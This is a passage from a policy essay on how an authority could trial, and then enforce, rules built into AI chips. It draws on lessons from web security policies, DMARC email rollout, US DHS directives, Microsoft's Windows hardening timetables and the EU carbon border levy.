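An amnesty also protects deliberate violators, who could do the work the rule would forbid while the trial lasts. The authority could limit the amnesty to violations of the candidate rule, so chip smuggling would remain a crime. It could also exclude very large training runs and any operator that tampered with its records.

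### Keeping the details secret

Evaders would find it harder to learn the rule's exact thresholds if the authority kept them secret. But honest operators would also find it harder to tell whether a flag was a mistake, and some might avoid lawful work that seemed close to a threshold.

Keeping the thresholds secret also conflicts with the flexHEG proposal, which relies on an open-source design that every party can audit. Dalrymple wanted chip owners to know every policy. The approvers would have to see the thresholds before signing, so if they were rival governments, each could pass them to its own companies. Delaying the operator's copy of each record would reveal less about the thresholds, but the owner could no longer check what the chip was sending.

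### Comparing chips inside and outside the trial

Comparing chips in the trial with chips outside it could show whether operators are moving jobs to avoid the log. The authority would need basic information about work on the outside chips, so it would have to monitor operators that may have declined to take part.

The comparison can also exaggerate the change. Suppose two groups of chips would each normally run 100 risky jobs, and an operator moves ten jobs from the trial group to the other. The groups now run 90 and 110, a difference of 20, although only ten jobs moved. Assigning each company's chips to a single group would prevent most of this, but with 50 operators the groups would be small.

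If old logs contain the right measurements, the authority can also replay the rule on jobs that ran before anyone knew about the trial. A sharp fall in flags after the announcement would suggest that operators had changed their behaviour, though a new generation of software could have the same effect.

### Short periods of enforcement without notice

The authority could also enforce the rule for a day or two at random during the trial. Operators would then have to assume that the chips might block any job, and evaders could no longer test what the rule allows without risking a block.

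Some trucking companies avoid inspections they know are coming. American regulators hold four large inspection campaigns a year and announce three of them in advance. *Many Truckers Will Stay Home During This Week's Inspection Blitz* (Gordon, 2022), citing research by Balthrop and Scott, reports that between 14 and 16 per cent of single-truck companies stay off the road during the announced campaigns. But only the announced campaigns led companies to maintain their trucks better, with maintenance violations falling by 1.8 per cent over about two months. Unannounced inspections are therefore better for measuring normal behaviour, although advance notice may do more to improve it.

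Enforcement should also be timed so that operators have no reason to relax after it. Liang, an economist at Peking University, found that a truck's accident rate rises sharply just after an inspection, because regulators rarely inspect the same truck again soon. If each week of a chip trial had a 5 per cent chance of including enforcement, regardless of what had happened before, operators could never assume that the next week would be free of it. Over a year, the chance of at least one week with enforcement would be 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93 per cent.

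The main drawback is that false blocks would stop real work. At $2 per chip-hour, wrongly stopping 20,000 chips for a day would cost $960,000, so operators would probably want compensation before they agreed. The approvers would also have to sign the enforcing version in advance.

Surprise enforcement is also hard to combine with honest attestation. If a chip's signed statement lists its current mode, the operator can see when enforcement starts and hold back risky jobs until it ends, but other governments cannot rely on a statement that does not disclose the mode. The statement could instead read "report-only, with occasional enforcement" throughout the trial, which would be true every day without revealing the enforcement days.

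## Deciding when the rule starts to bind

Even a well-run trial achieves little if nobody acts on its results. The rule authority eventually has to enforce the rule, revise it or drop it. The history of web and email security suggests that, without a deadline, many report-only rules are never enforced.

### Trials that never lead to enforcement

*Complex Security Policy?* (Roth, Barron and colleagues, 2020) used the Internet Archive's saved copies to follow 10,000 popular websites from 2012 to the end of 2018. In that time, 449 of the sites used report-only mode to test a Content Security Policy that restricted what their pages could load. Of these, 233 (52 per cent) never enforced a policy of any kind afterwards, according to the detailed results, although the paper's introduction gives the number as 251 (56 per cent). Only 130 (29 per cent) went on to enforce restrictions on content. The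 other 86 enforced a policy only for simpler purposes, such as making browsers use encrypted connections.

Some of the 233 sites may have used report-only mode well, by dropping a policy that the reports showed would break the site. Others may have started testing shortly before the study ended. But the figures show that starting a trial is a poor predictor of enforcement.

A rule can also be enforced and still block almost nothing. Airbnb began testing a policy in November 2014 that permitted scripts from 17 sources. By late March 2015 the list had grown to 21, and the next day Airbnb changed the policy to permit scripts from any encrypted address. It began enforcing that version in May 2015 and changed it 222 times between then and December 2017, but the policy still did almost nothing to keep out hostile scripts. Airbnb did not settle on an enforced policy with a limited list of sources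 until March 2018, more than three years after its first test. A rule authority under pressure to finish could also enforce a rule that is too loose, so it should require the version it enforces to catch planted violations.

Email has a similar problem on a larger scale. A forger can put almost any address in the "From" line of a message. DMARC, an email security standard, lets the owner of a domain such as example.com publish instructions for messages that claim to come from the domain but fail an authenticity check. The owner can ask mail providers to reject these messages, send them to junk, or take no special action. The last setting, written `p=none`, works as a report-only mode because providers can still send the owner summaries of which messages passed and failed.

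*BOD 18-01*, the US Department of Homeland Security's 2017 order on email and web security, describes `p=none` as a temporary setting. But on 13 June 2026, 204,769 of the 398,597 popular sites with a DMARC record (51.4 per cent) were using it, according to Report URI's *10 years of watching the web*. Report URI sells monitoring tools, and its one-day count includes owners who had only just started. Its explanation is still plausible. It says that security settings have spread quickly where a large provider can turn them on for everyone, but have stalled where an owner has to come back and finish the job.

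### A deadline for American agencies

The DHS order gave civilian federal agencies 90 days to publish DMARC records with at least `p=none` and an address for reports. They then had until 16 October 2018, a year after the order, to switch to rejecting forged messages. They had to report their progress every 30 days until they finished, and DHS scanned their domains to check.

Fewer than 10 per cent of federal domains rejected forged messages when DHS issued the order, and at least 74 per cent did a year later, according to Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* (2018). Valimail, another email security company, tracked 1,315 federal domains and found that 57 per cent did at that point, up from 50 per cent at the start of that month. The two companies probably counted different sets of domains. Neither had a comparison group, but the fast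 rise, including an increase just before the due date, suggests that the deadline made a large difference.

The order looks much less successful if the measure is full compliance. GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020) found that only six of 83 agencies met all the email and web requirements on all their domains at the one-year deadline. By May 2019, agencies had completed between 83 and 99 per cent of the work on each requirement, but still only six were in full compliance, because three more had finished and three others had fallen out of compliance. A rule authority's results could differ just as much depending on whether it counts chips or operators, so it should choose the measure before the trial starts.

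Some agencies could not comply because their email suppliers would not let them turn off 3DES, an outdated encryption method. DHS gave them a temporary exception in September 2018, seven months after the deadline for turning off 3DES. In *Temporary Policy Exception for BOD 18-01*, Manfra asked each agency to name the supplier responsible, estimate, if possible, when the problem would end, and describe its interim safeguards. Once a supplier offered a fix and DHS notified the agency, the agency would have 30 days to comply.

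The exception covered only 3DES on email servers, so agencies still had to meet every other requirement, but it had no end date. More than 50 agencies depended on suppliers that did not let them turn off 3DES, according to a March 2019 government report that GAO cites. One supplier had begun to phase out 3DES by then but had not said when it would finish.

### How Microsoft moves from audit to enforcement

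Microsoft often introduces security changes to Windows logins in three stages. Servers first record what the new rule would block. A later update turns on enforcement but lets administrators switch back, and a final update removes that option.

One such change concerns digital certificates that people and computers use to log in. Some organisations matched certificates to accounts by username or email address, which an attacker could exploit to impersonate someone else. In May 2022 Microsoft began logging these weak matches. Its *KB5014754* advises administrators to turn on enforcement if a month passes without any warnings. Microsoft first planned to enforce the rule for everyone in May 2023, but postponed enforcement to November 2023 and then to February 2025. Administrators could still switch back until September 2025.

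Other changes moved faster. The dates in the table come from the same support page, Microsoft's *How to manage Kerberos KDC usage of RC4* (2026) and *Latest Windows hardening guidance and key dates* (2023). Microsoft last revised the hardening guidance in April 2025, so the July and October 2025 dates are the ones it planned at that time.

| Change to Windows logins | Logging begins | Enforcement by default | Option to switch back ends | Total time |
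|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stronger matching of certificates to accounts** | May 2022 | February 2025 | September 2025 | 40 months |
| **Stricter checks on signed user permissions** | April 2024 | January 2025 | April 2025 | 12 months |
| **Certificates only from approved issuers** | April 2025 | July 2025 | October 2025 | 6 months |
| **No RC4 encryption by default** | January 2026 | April 2026 | July 2026 | 6 months |

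The last change affects Kerberos, the system that issues login tickets on Windows networks. RC4 is an old encryption method that can help an attacker recover a password from a ticket. Microsoft published the full timetable in January 2026, and its *Enforcement phase for Kerberos RC4 protections begins* (2026) announced the final stage on 14 July. Administrators can still allow RC4 for individual accounts that need it. Chip operators with one unusual workload could ask for a similarly narrow exemption without delaying the rule for everyone else.

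Microsoft also warns that logins can fail after the switch even if the log is empty. The server records a warning only when it cannot issue a ticket with the newer encryption. If it issues the ticket but a non-Windows device cannot read it, the login fails on the device and the server may log nothing. Microsoft therefore tells customers to test such devices separately.

Microsoft sometimes sets an earliest date for enforcement but no deadline. In its April 2025 timetable for a Secure Boot change that it began introducing in May 2023, Microsoft said only that final enforcement would not start before January 2026 and that customers would get at least six months' notice. This protects customers from sudden enforcement, but without a deadline, enforcement may never start.

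The certificate change combined enforcement with reporting from the first stage. Windows rejected a weakly matched certificate if it was older than the account, unless an administrator had allowed for the gap. Other weak matches only produced a warning. A rule authority could likewise enforce against the clearest violations first. For example, it could block chips that appear to be 5,000 kilometres outside the permitted area and only record those that appear to be 50 kilometres outside. The enforced part would still need a short test beforehand, since a wrong table entry can make a chip's position look impossible.

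### The European Union's carbon border levy

From October 2023 to December 2025, the European Union required importers to report the greenhouse gases emitted in making goods such as steel, cement and fertiliser, but did not charge them for these emissions. The law set the end date in advance, and a levy applies to goods imported from January 2026.

The reporting period also helped change the rule. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting importers that bring in no more than 50 tonnes of the main covered goods a year, and the EU adopted the change that October. The Commission based its case partly on data from the reporting period, and estimated that the exemption would free about 90 per cent of importers from the levy while keeping about 99 per cent of the emissions covered. The change was also part of a wider effort to reduce paperwork for businesses, so the data were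 probably not the only reason.

The EU also postponed certificate sales, so importers will not be able to buy the certificates that pay for their 2026 imports until February 2027. The obligation still started on time, but the authorities and importers got another year to prepare for payment. A chip rule could also use two dates, for example by counting violations from the first and letting chips block work from the second.

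### A procedure for ending a chip trial

The authority should fix its criteria before it sees any results, because afterwards everyone will know which threshold favours their side. The table gives an example for a trial with 50 operators. Its numbers are invented, and a real authority would choose its own using the sample-size limits described earlier.

| Question | Condition for enforcing the rule |
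|---|---|
| **Did enough chips take part?** | At least 45 operators took part, and 95 per cent of their chips reported throughout |
| **Does the rule block lawful work?** | Analysts have found the cause of every confirmed false block, and the final round produced no new ones |
| **Does it catch violations?** | The evaluator caught all 60 violations planted in the final month |
| **Does the enforcement action work?** | In a drill, 300 chips stopped and restarted correctly |
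| **Can the authority undo a mistake?** | In a rehearsal, it withdrew the rule from test chips within 24 hours |

Microsoft's test of one month without warnings is simpler. But like the evaluation period in its driver policy, it can miss work that happens rarely, and it would let an operator delay a chip rule by deliberately breaking it. The conditions in the table count only unexplained false blocks, so a deliberate violation would not delay the rule. Disputed flags still need a limit, and the authority could agree in advance to proceed if, for example, no more than five cases remained unresolved after an independent review.

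A named person or panel should compare the results with the criteria and, by a fixed date, publish a decision to enforce the rule, extend the trial or withdraw the rule. They should explain any departure from the criteria. Neither the engineers who wrote the rule nor the operators should make this decision, since the engineers may be too ready to believe that the rule works and enforcement would burden the operators.

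Extensions need limits too. The authority might allow two of 60 days each. To get one, the panel would have to state which condition the trial had failed, who would fix the problem and by when, and what would reduce the risk in the meantime. DHS set similar requirements for agencies that could not turn off 3DES. If only three operators had a problem, the extension should cover only them. After the second extension, the panel would have to enforce the rule or withdraw it. A revised rule could then begin a new trial, with new criteria and a new deadline.

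### New signatures or an automatic date

To carry out the decision, the chips also need either new signatures or a switch-on date that the approvers signed at the start.

Requiring fresh signatures can stall the switch from report-only to binding even if nobody objects to the rule. If five approvers must all sign, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of signing on time, the chance that all five do is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. An approver might also withhold its signature, perhaps to protect its own companies or to win a concession on something else.

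If the rule starts to bind automatically on a set date, anyone who wants a delay has to act before then. But the rule may bind before anyone has read the results, much as Google's grace period expired in 2020 with a serious error still in place. A set date also gives opponents less reason to help fix the rule if they think they can get the whole trial cancelled.

Setting an enforcement date is harder when rulesets expire before it. If rulesets expire every three months and a trial lasts a year, the approvers will have to renew the ruleset several times before the enforcement date. Where every approver must sign, any of them could refuse to renew it with the date included. To prevent this, they could sign the trial at the start as a separate package that lasts the whole year. They would then give up their veto for longer, which some governments might not accept.

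A combination might work better than either method alone. The package could set an enforcement date but let any two of the five approvers postpone it by 60 days, at most twice. Before enforcing the rule, each chip would also require a signed statement from an independent auditor that the authority had published the trial results at least 30 days earlier. The auditor would not judge whether the rule was good. If any one of several auditors could sign, no single auditor could delay enforcement. If the authority published nothing, the rule would stay in report-only mode until the package expired, and the chips would then delete it.

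This arrangement gives approvers time to read the results but can't make them do so. It also lets two approvers delay an urgent rule by up to 120 days. For a rule against a rapidly growing danger, the authority might require three approvers for a postponement or allow only one postponement.

### The cost of another month

A longer trial reduces the chance of enforcing a faulty rule, but the harm the rule is meant to prevent continues during the trial. Each month, the authority can weigh the risk of enforcing the rule too early against the harm of waiting another month.

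All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a serious fault in the rule would cost $500 million, roughly the cost of leaving a million chips idle for ten days at $2 per chip-hour. Suppose also that there is a 4 per cent chance that the rule both has such a fault and would show it under enforcement, and that each month without the rule allows $6 million of harm.

| Extra month of trial | Chance of a serious fault | Expected saving | Harm from waiting | Better choice |
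|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | Falls from 4% to 2% | $10 million | $6 million | Wait |
| **Second** | Falls from 2% to 1.5% | $2.5 million | $6 million | Enforce the rule |

The expected saving is the fall in the chance of a fault multiplied by the cost of the fault. For the first month, this is 0.02 × $500 million, or $10 million. At these costs, another month is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of a fault by more than 1.2 percentage points ($6 million divided by $500 million).

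Looking only one month ahead can give the wrong answer when some work happens rarely. Suppose instead that the first extra month would cut the chance of a fault from 4 to 3.5 per cent, and the second, when operators run their quarterly jobs, would cut it to 1 per cent. The first month alone saves $2.5 million, which does not seem worth the $6 million of harm from waiting. But waiting both months saves $15 million and causes $12 million of harm, so the authority should wait for both.

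How quickly the authority can undo a mistake may matter more than the length of the trial. If it arranged in advance for a smaller group of approvers to suspend the rule, and this cut the repair time from ten days to one, the same fault would cost about $50 million. The first extra month of the trial would then save only $1 million, so the authority should enforce the rule immediately. Microsoft's timetables provide this kind of protection through a middle stage, when enforcement is on but administrators can switch back. For chips, though, the power to suspend a rule should stay with the approvers.

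The hardest number to estimate is the harm from waiting. If it were $2 million a month instead of $6 million, the second month in the table would be worth it too. For a rule against smuggling, the authority might use the number of chips that go missing each month to estimate the harm. For a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened, any figure would be mostly judgement. The calculation can still show how large the harm would have to be to justify enforcing the rule now, and the approvers can debate whether harm that large is plausible.

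A faulty rule mainly hurts operators, while leaving a rule unenforced may hurt the public. The panel therefore has to count both harms, and should publish its estimates so that operators and the public can challenge them.

### Skipping or shortening the trial in an emergency

In an emergency, the harm from waiting can outweigh the benefit of a full trial. Suppose the harm in the example rose from $6 million to $60 million a month. Even a perfect trial would save at most $20 million (4 per cent of $500 million). Ten days of waiting would do $20 million of harm, so a longer trial would cost more than it saved.

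A trial of a day or two might still be worthwhile, because some of the worst errors appear almost immediately. With hourly location checks, the mistyped latency table would produce 20,000 would-block records within an hour. Engineers could also run the rule on old logs and measure its processor use on a few test clusters. The authority should skip even this short trial only if a delay of hours could allow irreversible damage, for example because someone is already stealing a dangerous model.

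Emergency powers need limits, or the authority may start to use them for convenience. In 2019, Cloudflare released a faulty rule through the fast process it kept for urgent threats, although the rule was not urgent. American law separates urgent from ordinary cases more clearly, by giving DHS a distinct power to issue emergency directives when there is a substantial threat to an agency's information security. According to GAO, DHS had issued one emergency directive by November 2019, compared with eight ordinary directives since 2015.

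A short deadline does not guarantee a fast response. In September 2016 DHS gave agencies 45 days to fix urgent flaws in network equipment. GAO reports that they had fixed only about half the affected devices after six months and finished in October 2018. Some of the equipment was old and needed replacing. An emergency chip rule could face similar delays if operators can wait up to three months before installing a new ruleset. The authority would need a faster way to deliver the rule, such as short-term operating licences that require the new version.

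An emergency rule should expire automatically, perhaps after 14 days, unless the approvers renew it. It should use the mildest enforcement action that deals with the threat, such as pausing a job and saving its progress. While the rule is in force, analysts could study the jobs it blocks and ask operators about mistakes. The authority could meanwhile test a more careful permanent version in report-only mode, with the usual criteria and a deadline.

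### Testing the next version beside the binding one

The authority will need to update any rule that lasts, because developers will change their software and evaders will find gaps. A chip can hold two rulesets, so it can test the replacement in report-only mode while the current version still binds.

A longer trial is easier to justify if the old version of the rule stays in force. In the earlier example, each month without enforcement led to $6 million of harm. If an existing version already prevented $5 million of that, waiting for the new one would lead to only $1 million of harm a month. The second extra month, which saves $2.5 million, would then be worthwhile.

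Analysts can also focus on the jobs that the two versions treat differently. Suppose the old version blocks 20 jobs and the new one would block 26, 18 of which the old version also blocks. Analysts then need to examine only the two jobs that the new version would allow and the eight that it would newly block.

This comparison works better for a stricter rule than for a looser one. If the new version would allow a kind of job that the old one blocks, operators may have stopped submitting such jobs, leaving few examples in the log. And when the old version stops a job halfway, there is no record of what the new version would have done later in that job. To test a looser rule, the authority could temporarily exempt a few operators from the old one and see which jobs they run.

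Roth and colleagues found that few websites used report-only mode by itself, and even fewer ran a report-only policy alongside an enforced one. Airbnb ran both from March 2018 until the study ended.

A rule's replacement needs its own deadline, because having a binding rule in place can make replacing it seem less urgent. AARP, the American organisation for older people, spent a month in late 2017 testing a stricter policy for its website, then loosened it again. A year later the loosened policy was still in report-only mode. The policy AARP did enforce controlled only which other sites could embed its pages.
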